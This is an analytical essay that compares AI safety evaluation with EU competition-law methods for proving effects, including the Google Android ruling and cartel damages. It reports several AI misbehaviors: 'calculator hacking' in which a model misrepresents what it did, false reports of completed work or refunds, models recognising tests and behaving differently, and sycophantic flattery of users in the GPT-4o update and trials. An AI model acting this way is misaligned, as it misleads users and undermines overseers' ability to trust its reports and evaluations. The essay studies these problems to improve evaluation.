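Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four dispositions: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism, which means giving opinions on things one does not know about. For each disposition, they produced about 250 multiple-choice questions, which they kept easy so that mistakes would reflect the disposition. GPT-4.1 assigned each question its limits, following a written scale from −3 to +3. The team then ran twelve models without instructions and with seven instructions, one neutral and six pushing the model toward either end of the scale with varying strength. The estimate of θ is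 the value that makes a model's pattern of right and wrong answers most likely.

The estimates mostly followed the instructions, with correlations of 0.9 or more for most combinations of model and disposition. Without those instructions, the models differed a good deal. Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 for risk aversion, which is close to reckless, while a small DeepSeek model scored +1.10.

The estimates move when they should, which is reassuring. But if an instruction can shift a disposition so easily, the result describes the model together with its instructions. *EigenBench* (2025) compared the influence of model and persona on a different measure, how well models live up to a set of values. It combined five models with five personas, including a utilitarian and a corporate one. The persona explained 79% of the variation in scores and the model 21%.

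Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also checked whether dispositions help predict performance on other tasks. They trained a classifier to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using ratings of 18 capabilities the question requires, and then added ratings for dispositions. They scored the classifier by how often it ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5.

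The first check used 360 questions. The accompanying text did not answer half of them, so a model inclined to give opinions beyond its knowledge (ultracrepidarianism) would get those wrong. For models that had not been pushed toward or away from this tendency, the score rose from 0.673 to 0.689 when the classifier also had the ultracrepidarianism rating. The second check used six existing sets of questions, including ones from law school and college admission tests, none of them written to test dispositions. When the classifier had already seen other questions from the same sets, adding dispositions raised the score by 0.0015, which could easily be chance. On a set it had not seen, they raised the score by 0.019, and predictions improved for ten of the twelve models.

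So dispositions carry over to new tasks, but they improve the predictions only a little. The predictions were also about correct answers to test questions, which is very different from predicting harm.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, released in October 2026, extends the method to 28 dispositions, including altruism, need for power and Machiavellianism. It contains 8,376 questions. One AI model wrote each question to fit a target range on the scale, and another estimated the range from the question without seeing the target. The two ranges matched exactly for 30.5% of questions, and both ends were within one level of each other for 83.2%. The rate of exact matches varied from 62.1% for cooperativeness to 6.2% for psychopathy.

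These figures show that two models can apply the same written scale in roughly the same way, but not that the scale measures a real tendency. The battery includes no estimate of any model's dispositions. Evaluators will have to use the scale to find out whether it predicts anything.

### From the test to use, and from use to harm

The clubs had already announced the Portuguese football pact when the authority examined it, so the authority had to infer only that the pact would harm competition. An evaluator who finds a harmful disposition in a test has to infer both that the model will behave the same way in use and that this behavior will harm someone.

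Suppose, for illustration, that a model that fails a certain test has a 0.3 chance of regularly behaving the same way in use, and a 0.9 chance of doing harm if it does. The chance of harm by this route is 0.3 times 0.9, or 0.27. For a cartel with the same 0.9 chance of doing harm, the figure stays at 0.9, because the authority has proved the agreement.

In an object case, an authority must still prove the conduct, even though it need not prove the harm. If an evaluator applies this rule and treats harm as certain once the behavior occurs, the 0.27 rises only to 0.3. To condemn the model outright, the evaluator would also have to assume that the test proves what the model will do in use. Competition law does not support that step, and on these figures an evaluator who took it would be wrong about 73 times in 100.

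The 0.3 in this example is the chance that the model will behave badly regularly, not the share of conversations in which it does so. The difference is important because even a low rate of misbehavior can make it nearly certain that somebody gets hurt when a model is widely used. A model that misbehaves once in 100,000 conversations will do so about ten times a day if it has a million conversations a day.

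When cement makers promise each other a price, the promise is already the conduct that the authority has to prove, because Article 101 prohibits the agreement itself. The agreement is also a kind of forecast, since the firms may still undercut the price. But the promise gives each firm a reason to expect the others to keep to it, whereas nobody is relying on a model to repeat what it did in a test.

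A better objection is that regulators often act on tests alone. They can order a carmaker to fix faulty brakes before anyone has crashed. But engineers have good reason to expect brakes that fail on a test track to fail on the road too. Evaluators would be justified in having the same confidence in their tests if they had similar evidence about AI models.

### How well tests predict behavior in use

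Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* that testing a model by itself cannot provide that evidence. They write behavior in use as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is the scaffolding around it, such as instructions, memory and tools, and C is the context, including the users and whoever supervises the system. Their example is two medical services that use the same model. One passes questions straight to the model, while the other makes it ask about the patient's history, medication and allergies first. The model therefore answers a question about a drug interaction at once in the first service but not in the second. Testing the model alone could not distinguish the two services, because the model is the same in both.

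The argument is sound, but it shows only that a test of M cannot settle B unless S and C are fixed or make no difference, not how much difference they usually make. Vishwarupe and colleagues offer two studies to address that question. In the first, two coders examined 16 well-known tests of AI models. None scored whether an answer helps the user check it, and only one gave even partial credit for letting the user steer how the model works. This establishes that the tests leave out things that matter in use, but not that their scores fail to predict behavior in use.

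The second study is more relevant to the question. The team ran three models on 15 prompts under four sets of instructions, and raters scored the 180 transcripts without knowing which instructions the model had received. One set told the model to state its assumptions and uncertainties and to suggest ways of checking its answer. These instructions raised Claude Opus 4.7's score for helping users verify answers from 0.42 to the maximum of 2. GPT-4o scored 0.33 under every set of instructions. Llama 4 Scout responded only weakly and did best with no special instructions. An evaluator who predicted GPT-4o's response from Claude's would have been badly wrong. But the study was small and tested helpful habits in a laboratory, so its results don't show how inaccurate a forecast of harmful behavior would be.

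Ordinary changes of task can have similar effects. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.2 million choices by five models between pairs of options, presented either alone or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models' broad priorities stayed the same, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. The task mattered far more than the wording of the question, so rewording each question six ways would not have revealed the problem.

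The product and the model can also change after the test. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) recommends testing the interface people use as well as the programming interface evaluators tend to rely on, because testing only the latter can miss properties of the finished product. Further training can also have unexpected effects. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained to claim that it is sentient often becomes more power-seeking. After a seemingly harmless change, a developer may therefore need to repeat tests that appear unrelated to it.

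Few test developers have checked their tests against behavior in use. Petrova and Burden ran their 904 scenarios on 24 models and found that models that did well on one behavior tended to do well on others, with a single factor explaining 60% of the variation. A tendency that general might show up in use, but it overlaps substantially with general capability, and Petrova and Burden leave the comparison with incident reports and user complaints to future work. In *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), developers of safety tests said they got no feedback on whether anyone used their tests as intended. They also said they did not use published tests in their own safety evaluations.

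The best evidence comes from OpenAI, which can compare its forecasts with how its models later behave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the last reply and had a new model write its own. An automated grader counted the misbehavior in these replies and, after the release, in real conversations with the new model. Before looking at the results for GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts for the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving users about tools.

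The team compared this method with one of OpenAI's usual tests, a collection of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When a type of misbehavior became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, the simulation had correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The difficult prompts had done so 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

This result should worry anyone who wants to condemn models on their dispositions, because most tests of disposition are much more like the difficult prompts than the simulation. But it is not conclusive, because the difficult prompts covered only forbidden content, which made up nine of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, and because they are mainly meant to test how a model handles hard cases, not how often it will misbehave.

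The simulation also forecast the rates themselves fairly well. Across three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the median error at a factor of 1.5, like forecasting 15 cases per 100,000 when there are 10.

The correlation is probably less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehavior are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, an evaluator could have predicted the rates about as well by assuming that the new model would behave exactly like the old one. The simulation was more accurate than that assumption for 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average. Forecasts are most useful when rates change, and the simulation was more accurate for eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

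Its worst mistake concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model does arithmetic with its web browser while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Calculator hacking closely resembles falsely reporting that work is finished, which seemed a good candidate for condemnation without proof of harm. Even if calculator hacking fits that category well, an evaluator relying on this forecast would have greatly underestimated how common it was.

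Williams and colleagues trace most of the error to differences between the simulated and real software, not to changes in what users asked for. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the software, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This supports the view of Vishwarupe and colleagues that a model's surroundings matter, but it also suggests that better engineering could remove much of the problem. The simulation would, however, have revealed calculator hacking before release if it had been applied to GPT-5.1, the model in which the behavior first appeared.

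The method has other limits. The team used the same grader before and after release, so a fault in the grader could distort both figures without showing up in the comparison. The data excluded business customers and coding agents, and the method cannot measure behavior that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages. It also requires records of real conversations, which outsiders rarely have. When the team used a public collection of older conversations instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The team also counted misbehavior without checking whether it hurt anyone, so harm would still have to be proved or presumed even if the forecast were perfect.

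Models can also often detect when they are being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labeled almost all transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of simulated ones. Simulated conversations therefore seem to avoid most of this problem.

Recognizing a test may not change a model's behavior, but if it makes the model behave better, evaluators may clear a model that is harmful in use. They can also make the opposite error and judge a harmless model harmful, since Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that a contrived scenario may lead a model to play the part it seems to call for. More test runs would repeat the same bias in either case. Judges do not have this problem with a contract, because its terms do not change when they read it.

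An evaluator who wants to use something like the object category should therefore show that the behavior occurs in use, or that this kind of test has predicted it well in the past, before arguing about whether harm can be presumed. If the model replaces an earlier one in the same product, replaying old conversations can provide much of this evidence. But a new kind of product has no old conversations, and an existing product may have too few to reveal very rare behavior. The evaluator then has little to go on except scenarios designed to provoke the model. A failure in these scenarios is a good reason to release the model to a few users first and watch what it does, but it is weak evidence that the model will do harm.

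## How courts and economists establish effects on a market

If an evaluator releases a model to a few users and something goes wrong, the model may not be the cause, because the same trouble might have occurred without it. Competition authorities have this problem whenever they cannot condemn conduct by its object and have to show its effects. They can look up the prices that firms charged, but not the prices the firms would have charged without the conduct. Economists call the situation without the conduct the counterfactual.

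### From a theory of harm to a comparison

An authority usually starts with a theory of harm, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) describe as the economic mechanism by which conduct can directly or indirectly harm consumers in its particular setting. For the tied pubs of Frankfurt, the theory would be that a new brewer cannot find outlets, so the existing brewers face less competition and drinkers pay more or have fewer beers to choose from. An economist can check most of these steps, for example by counting the tied pubs and finding out whether any brewer tried to enter the market and failed.

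The theory also determines what the economist measures. If it predicts higher prices, the obvious approach is to compare prices before and after the conduct began. The Commission notes that authorities often do this, since they cannot observe the market without the conduct. But wages, fuel costs and demand may also have changed, and unless the economist can account for each of these changes, the comparison will attribute their effects on prices to the conduct.

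Economists can reduce this problem by adding a second market where the conduct did not occur. Suppose that cement makers in one region form a cartel and their price rises from 100 to 125. Over the same period, the price in a similar region without a cartel rises from 100 to 110. The second region suggests that cement would have become dearer by 10 anyway, so the effect of the cartel is:

(125 − 100) − (110 − 100) = 15

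The counterfactual price is 110, so the cartel's customers paid 15, or 13.6%, more than they would have without the cartel. A before-and-after comparison would have given an overcharge of 25. Economists call the method difference-in-differences because it subtracts one change from another. The two markets do not need to start at the same price. If the comparison price had risen from 80 to 90, the estimated overcharge would still be 15.

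The method also works with prices from after a cartel ends. *The Difference-in-Differences Approach to the Estimation of Cartel Damage* (Maier-Rigaud and Sudaric, 2019) gives an example in which a product costs €8 during the cartel and €10 afterward, while the price in a comparison market rises from €6 to €9. The gap between the markets is €2 during the cartel and €1 afterward, so the cartel added €1 to a competitive price of €7. Looking only at the cartel market would suggest that the cartel kept prices down, because costs rose sharply after it ended.

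### Parallel trends

All of this depends on an assumption that economists call parallel trends: without the cartel, prices in the two markets would have changed by the same amount. Let Y₀ be the price before the cartel and Y₁ the price during it, and let (0) mark the price that would occur without a cartel. With E standing for an average, the assumption is:

E[Y₁(0) − Y₀(0) | cartel market] = E[Y₁(0) − Y₀(0) | comparison market]

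*Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) gives an equivalent definition. It adds that the earlier prices must not already reflect the coming cartel, as they would if the cement makers had begun to cooperate before its official start. Nobody can check the equation directly, because Y₁(0) for the cartel market is the counterfactual price, which is never observed.

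The assumption can fail when something else affects the two markets differently. If the cartel's region depends more on imported fuel, the price there might have risen to 118 without the cartel. The true effect would then be 7, less than half the estimate of 15.

The method can also fail because the cartel affects the comparison market. When cartel members raise their prices, some customers turn to other sellers, who can then charge more as well. Economists call this an umbrella effect. *Estimating Consumer Damages in Cartel Cases* (Laitenberger and Smuda, 2013) found one among German detergents. It estimated that a cartel had overcharged consumers by 6.7 to 6.9%, and that umbrella pricing had cost them about €7.34 million. In the cement example, if the comparison price would have been only 105 without the extra demand from the cartel's customers, the true effect is 20, and the method understates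 it.

The estimated effect also depends on whether economists compare price changes in money or in percentages. If the comparison price rises from 80 to 88, it has risen by 8, or 10%. An economist who expects that cement would have risen by the same amount puts its counterfactual price at 108, while one who expects the same percentage rise puts it at 110. The estimated effect is then 17 or 15, and at most one of these estimates can be right.

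Economists can look for warning signs by checking whether the two prices moved together when there was no cartel, ideally both before and after it. Maier-Rigaud and Sudaric stress that such checks are never conclusive, because the markets could have diverged during the cartel for reasons unrelated to it. If they did, it may be impossible to tell whether the estimate is too high or too low. A randomized experiment would avoid much of this problem, but economists cannot assign cartels to markets at random.

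### The Spanish car cartel

A study of Spanish car prices shows how much these problems matter with real data. Spain's competition authority found in 2015 that 21 car distributors had exchanged confidential information, including information about their future conduct, between February 2006 and August 2013. Their brands accounted for about 91% of Spanish car distribution. The distributors had not agreed on prices, so it was less obvious than in an ordinary cartel that buyers had paid more.

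*Causal evidence of antitrust damages in the car manufacturers' cartel in Spain* (Jiménez, García-Galindo and Ordóñez-de-Haro, 2026) compares the list prices of cartel brands in Spain with the prices of the same brands in 26 other European countries from 2000 to 2011. The average Spanish price before tax fell by 4.1%, from €18,807 before the cartel to €18,042 during it, while the average in the other countries fell by 9.2%. The comparison suggests that the cartel kept Spanish prices higher than they would otherwise have been, although the Spanish prices alone could be read as showing that it made cars cheaper.

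These averages are also misleading because they cover different mixtures of cars. Mercedes-Benz, one of the most expensive brands, joined only in March 2010, so most of its prices count toward the average before the cartel and few toward the average during it. Jiménez and colleagues therefore adjusted for each car's brand, model and exact version, as well as for the country, its total car sales and two Spanish schemes that subsidized replacing old cars.

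Their preferred estimate is that the cartel raised prices by about 9.3%, or roughly €1,500 on a car listed at €18,000. The other main estimates ranged from 7.7% to 11.5%.

The checks mostly support this. In the five years before each brand joined, the team found no significant difference between price trends in Spain and elsewhere (p = 0.45), although a test like this can easily miss a modest difference. The team also repeated the analysis as if the cartel had operated in France, Italy or Germany. It found no significant effect for France or Italy, but German prices appeared to fall by 1.6%, which was significant at the 10% level. The team's summary of these tests as showing no significant effects is therefore slightly too generous. Still, one result like this in three tests could well be chance, and 1.6% is small compared with 9.3%.

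Prices for brands outside the cartel also rose in Spain relative to other countries, by about 11.3%, though the team had few observations for them. Jiménez and colleagues suggest an umbrella effect, which is plausible when the cartel covers most of the market. But these prices would also have risen if something unrelated to the cartel had made all cars more expensive in Spain, and in that case the estimate for the cartel would be too high. It is hard to separate these explanations with the data.

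Other weaknesses probably make the estimate too low. The authority saw signs that the exchanges began as early as 2004, in which case some of the "before" prices were already inflated. List prices also leave out discounts, which the authority believed the cartel had reduced. A potential claimant funded the research, which is reason for some caution, although the team has published its data. The evidence that Spanish buyers paid more is fairly good, but the 9.3% figure is less certain.

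### What the law counts as an effect

Economists often make such estimates for damages claims, in which buyers try to recover what they overpaid. An authority that only has to establish an infringement often needs to prove much less, because legal "effects" include potential effects.

The Commission's guidelines of September 3, 2026 explain how to establish effects under Article 102, the rule against abuse of a dominant position. They do not cover agreements under Article 101, but the Commission notes that the two articles must be interpreted consistently, with allowance for their differences. The guidelines concern exclusionary effects, meaning that the conduct makes it harder for competitors to enter, grow or stay in a market. An authority does not have to show that consumers have suffered direct harm.

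According to the European Commission, potential effects must be more than hypothetical. A plan that a dominant firm never carried out is not an abuse. Once the firm has acted, the authority must show that the conduct was capable of excluding competitors, but need not prove that it did. The conduct must make exclusion more likely, but it need not be the only cause. It also does not have to affect a minimum share of the market.

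The Commission judges whether conduct was capable of excluding rivals by the facts and circumstances that existed when the firm acted. Suppose a dominant bakery pays supermarkets to keep a new rival's bread off their shelves, and the rival survives only because an unexpected investor covers its losses. The Commission can still find that the payments were capable of excluding the rival. Later events can still serve as evidence. If rivals leave the market after the conduct begins, that supports the case against the firm. If nothing happens, that suggests the conduct may have been harmless, but competitors may have survived for some other reason, such as an unrelated change in the market. The firm must therefore also produce evidence that the conduct was incapable of excluding anyone.

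This rule has a good reason behind it, because an authority that had to wait for competitors to fail could rarely save them. However, it also makes the theory of harm harder to refute. An economist would normally regard ten years without any sign of exclusion as strong evidence against the theory, but under the guidelines that is not enough by itself to reject it. The evidence an authority needs at the outset also depends on the type of conduct, and for some types it can rely on a presumption.

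One way to show capability is to ask whether the conduct could exclude an equally efficient competitor, an imaginary firm that is as efficient as the dominant firm but not dominant itself. Competition is supposed to drive out inefficient firms, so the test helps distinguish exclusion from ordinary success.

For example, a shop needs 100 crates of a drink. It must buy 80 from the dominant producer because its customers insist on that brand, so a rival can compete only for the other 20. The producer charges €10 a crate but takes 10% off the whole order if the shop buys all 100 from it. The shop would pay the producer €900 for 100 crates or €800 for 80, so a rival can charge at most €100 for the remaining 20, or €5 each. If the dominant producer and an equally efficient rival both have costs of €6 a crate, the rival would lose at least €1 on every crate, even though the dominant producer earns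 €3 a crate at its discounted price of €9.

The test works best when the conduct concerns prices. It is less useful when a firm excludes rivals by other means, or when the market makes it practically impossible for an equally efficient rival to emerge. The Commission adds that in such a market even a less efficient rival may restrain the dominant firm, so excluding that rival can matter.

### *Google Android*

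Google's Android operating system ran on about 80% of smart mobile devices by July 2018. In a dispute over Android, Google argued that the authorities should have used both a counterfactual and the equally efficient competitor test. Advocate General Kokott (2025), who advised the Court of Justice of the European Union on the appeal, wrote that one issue the Court would have to decide was whether these two analyses were needed. *Judgment of the Court* (2026), known as *Google Android*, rejected Google's appeal on July 2, 2026 and left in place a fine of €4.125 billion.

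Phone makers that wanted to include Google's app store also had to install its search app and its Chrome browser. The Commission argued that this harmed competition because people tend to keep using whatever is already on their phones, a tendency it called status quo bias. It said rival search engines would then get fewer searches, and less of the revenue and data they needed to improve. Google replied that anyone could easily download a rival app, and that few people did so because they preferred Google's.

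Google also argued that the Commission had to compare the real market with a realistic alternative. Google gave phone makers Android and its app store for free in return for installing its apps. It said that without this condition, the free system might not have been viable, and rivals might have had no better opportunities. This objection is serious because an authority that ignores what would have replaced the conduct may overstate its harm.

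The Court nevertheless held that the Commission did not need a counterfactual analysis. An authority must prove that the conduct caused the effects, but it can rely on a range of evidence and need not use any particular method. It also does not have to prove actual effects, because the conduct need only be capable of excluding competitors. Google could cite the benefits of its free system as a justification, but it had to prove them. The General Court had rejected its arguments on that point, and Google did not challenge this part of the ruling.

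Similarly, the judges accepted that the equally efficient competitor test can be relevant outside pricing cases, but said that it makes no sense where barriers to entry and network effects make it practically impossible for such a competitor to emerge. Network effects occur when a product becomes more useful as more people use it. The General Court had applied the test to another part of the case, in which Google shared advertising revenue with firms that installed no rival search service on an agreed range of devices. It found that the Commission had not proved that those payments were abusive. The General Court's two findings therefore rested on different methods, and the Court of Justice saw no error in that.

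The payments still counted as context for the installation conditions. Phone makers could in theory install a rival search app next to Google's, but the payments gave many of them a reason not to. Google argued that the payments alone would have had the same effect, so the installation conditions had added nothing. A counterfactual could test that claim, but the Court dismissed it because the General Court had found as fact that the two arrangements reinforced each other and that their effects could not be separated. This is not entirely satisfying as economics, because two effects can be hard to separate whether each is large or small.

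### When conduct spoils the evidence

People's choices are not a reliable measure of what they prefer if something has distorted those choices. In the dispute over downloads, both sides had an explanation for why few people downloaded rival apps. The low numbers suggest that users preferred Google's apps if they chose freely, but not if pre-installation distorted their choices.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that once an authority has established such a distortion, no one can infer from users' choices that the dominant firm's product was better. In practice, it may even be impossible to separate the effect of the bias from the effect of quality. Google could have tried to prove that its apps were better and that this explained the downloads, but it offered only an unsupported claim.

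The Commission used the low number of downloads as evidence of bias, then used the bias to reject another explanation for the low number. The Court accepted this because the Commission had established the bias separately, and the downloads only confirmed it. Google had also acknowledged that pre-installation makes people more likely to use an app. Without good separate evidence, the argument would be circular, and an authority could use it to dismiss any sign that customers liked a product.

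AI evaluators can run into the same problem. A customer who believes an agent's false report of a refund has no reason to complain at first, so an evaluator who counted complaints might conclude that the agent was doing well. Advani's check against the database avoided this, because the false reports could not change the database. A model may similarly earn high ratings by flattering its users.

### Potential effects and capability tests

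The object category can be compared to tests of a model's disposition, but the effect category covers both measured outcomes and inferences about what conduct could do. The study of Spanish car prices measured an outcome, while an authority that shows what conduct was capable of doing infers this from the conduct and its setting. That inference is closer to what AI evaluators do when they test a capability. Neither the Court nor the Commission draws this comparison, and it has limits.

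The main difference is that competition law considers whether conduct that has already occurred is capable of harming competition, while a capability test may concern something a model never does, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The closest legal equivalent would be a dominant firm that could drive out its rivals but has not tried to. Article 102 does not penalize that firm, because dominance is not unlawful in itself. An evaluator may still have good reasons to restrict a model because of what it can do, especially if the possible harm is catastrophic, but the law on effects does not provide those reasons.

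In *Google Android* the Court also repeated that an authority cannot rely on effects that conduct might have had in circumstances that did not exist at the time. Applied to AI evaluation, this rule would exclude much of the evidence from contrived scenarios, but not evidence from a simulation that closely matches how people use the model.

Some of the AI studies described earlier fit the idea of potential effects quite well. Smyth and colleagues showed how a false claim of a complete review could cause harm, and OpenAI's data on calculator hacking show that a behavior occurs in real use. An evaluator making a case like the Commission's would have to show both things about the same behavior: that it occurs in real use and that it could mislead people who rely on the model there. They would not have to find someone who had lost money.

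The rule about timing suits evaluators less well than courts. A court judges whether a firm acted lawfully, and it would be unfair to let the answer depend on later luck. An evaluator usually has to decide whether a model should stay in use. If a predicted harm has not appeared after a year of careful monitoring, that is relevant to the decision, even if the prediction was reasonable when the evaluator made it.

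## Measuring the outcomes of AI behavior

A year of monitoring that finds no sign of harm is reassuring only if the monitors measured the right thing and had something to compare it with. AI evaluators can measure how a model's behavior affects people in four main ways. They can randomly assign people to different models, release a model to some users before the rest, study usage records, or collect reports of harm.

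Flattery is a good case for comparing these methods because there is evidence of all four kinds about it. Researchers call it sycophancy, meaning a model's tendency to agree with users, praise them or endorse their actions, whether or not they deserve it. The theory of harm is plausible, though some flattery is probably just pleasant. If a chatbot tells people who have quarreled with a friend that they did nothing wrong, they may become surer that they were right, decide not to apologize and lose the friend.

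### Randomized trials of flattering chatbots

In a randomized trial, researchers decide by chance who gets which chatbot, which economists cannot do with cartels. The groups should then be alike on average in every other way, so one group shows roughly what would have happened to the other with a different chatbot.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes three trials with 2,405 people in the US. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a model that either endorsed their behavior or disapproved of it. On a seven-point scale, the people whose behavior the model endorsed rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. In the other two trials, people imagined themselves in a dilemma in which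 Reddit users had judged the person to be at fault, and read a single reply. The flattering reply raised people's ratings of how right they were by 2.04 and 1.53 points, and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 1.45 and 1.03 points.

These effects are large, but the trials compared an approving model with a disapproving one. Part of the difference may come from the disapproving model making people less sure of themselves, and the trials cannot separate this from the effect of flattery. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. The trials also did not establish who was at fault in the real conflicts, and a person who was in the right may lose little by not apologizing.

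*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 1,364 participants that compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one, a challenging one and no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. At the end, participants with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. The difference was a fifth of the usual spread between people (Cohen's d = 0.20). At that size, a randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the flattered group about 56% of the time.

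The flattered group also came closer to treating the chatbot as an equal alternative to friends and family for advice (d = 0.19). But the team found no evidence that its members spent less time with other people, felt less understood by them or showed less intellectual humility. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure rather than a main outcome, so the satisfaction result needs repeating before anyone relies on it much.

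In a further experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with a flattering chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more than one with a neutral chatbot did. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, reported large effects. The results may differ because Cheng and colleagues compared the flattering chatbot with a disapproving one rather than a neutral one, although the two teams also asked different questions.

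A third possible comparison is with no chatbot at all. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave each of 1,510 people ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger or put into a risky investment. For each decision, people first said which way they were leaning, then had no chat, a chat with an ordinary chatbot, or a chat with one instructed to be more flattering. Even the ordinary chatbot was flattering by the study's measure, since an average of 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning.

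If flattery pushes people further in the direction they already favor, the chatbot should widen the gap between people who lean toward a high choice and people who lean toward a low one. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore calculated:

Change in gap = (high leaners − low leaners, with chat) − (high leaners − low leaners, without chat)

Without a chat, the gap between high and low leaners was about 1.03 standard deviations. After a chat with the ordinary chatbot, the high leaners chose 0.113 lower and the low leaners 0.103 higher, narrowing the gap by about 0.22. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% had expected it to widen, although the survey had drawn their attention to flattery just before this question.

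The more flattering chatbot did not significantly change the gap in either direction. More flattery therefore kept people closer to their first inclination than an ordinary chatbot would have. But the ordinary chatbot also gave people useful information, and it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in decisions with a correct answer. For the other decisions, it is less clear that choices improved by becoming more alike, and none of the 30 decisions involved a quarrel with a friend.

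The political experiments in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), with 3,285 people, seem to fit this pattern. Conlon and Schwardmann report that standard models did not affect attitudes in these experiments, but more explicitly flattering or anti-flattering models sometimes did.

People can be better off with a flattering chatbot than with none, and better off still with one that flatters less. Someone deciding whether to let people use the chatbot needs to compare it with no chatbot, while a developer deciding how to train it needs to compare it with a less flattering one. A trial that makes only one of these comparisons can easily mislead someone who needs the other.

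### The GPT-4o update

A staged release can provide the evidence from real use that Vishwarupe and colleagues call for. The company gives a new version to a small share of users and compares them with users of the old version. If it chooses the users at random, as companies normally do in an A/B test, the release is also a randomized trial. But companies tend to measure what they already record, such as how often people click thumbs up or come back the next day.

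In April 2025 OpenAI tested several candidates for an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that users preferred one candidate's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to validate users and keep them talking.

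OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that a model update generally did well on automated tests, but none of the tests required before launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update despite their concerns because the user data was favorable.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

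OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the problem, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also used such ratings in its A/B tests, so it was partly testing the model on what it had trained the model to do. The good test results were some evidence that the training had worked, but much weaker evidence that the update was good for anyone. Flattery had probably distorted the ratings, much as pre-installation distorted the downloads in *Google Android*.

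Approval is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but flattery can raise approval without improving the advice. In trials by Cheng and colleagues, people rated flattering answers 9 to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more likely to say they would return to the model. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

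Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared approval with accuracy more directly by giving one model four different sets of instructions. They first tested how well each version kept to the truth when a simulated user repeatedly pressed it to change its answer. The version told to be objective ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the most flattering version 8.7%. But when 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the versions, those who used the objective one rated their satisfaction at an average of 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary one. In a separate study, 198 people each wrote emails with feedback from one of the versions, and the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between versions.

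Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so they did not show that people knowingly prefer wrong answers. The objective version may also have seemed colder. But a developer who chose among the four versions by satisfaction alone would have rejected the most accurate one.

More flattery does not reliably increase approval. Naveed and Fain's two flattering versions scored no better than the ordinary one, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more flattering chatbot slightly less useful. Users may be content with the amount of flattery they are used to. That could help explain the complaints in April 2025, but it does not explain why people in the A/B test liked the update.

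In this episode, the testers who judged the model's behavior were right and the user data pointed the other way. This does not show that testing dispositions is better than measuring outcomes, because the data measured users' approval, which was not the outcome that mattered most. A better test, based on the theory of harm, would have measured whether users made worse decisions or became less willing to admit fault, though that takes longer than counting clicks. OpenAI withdrew the update without waiting for such evidence. It decided that the behavior was unacceptable in itself, much as a court does when it condemns an agreement by its object. It has since promised to block launches based on testers' judgments even when A/B tests look good.

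An A/B test also cannot detect a harm that both versions cause, so a new model could do as much harm as a harmful predecessor and still pass. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored was one of the updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic.

### Usage data and incident reports

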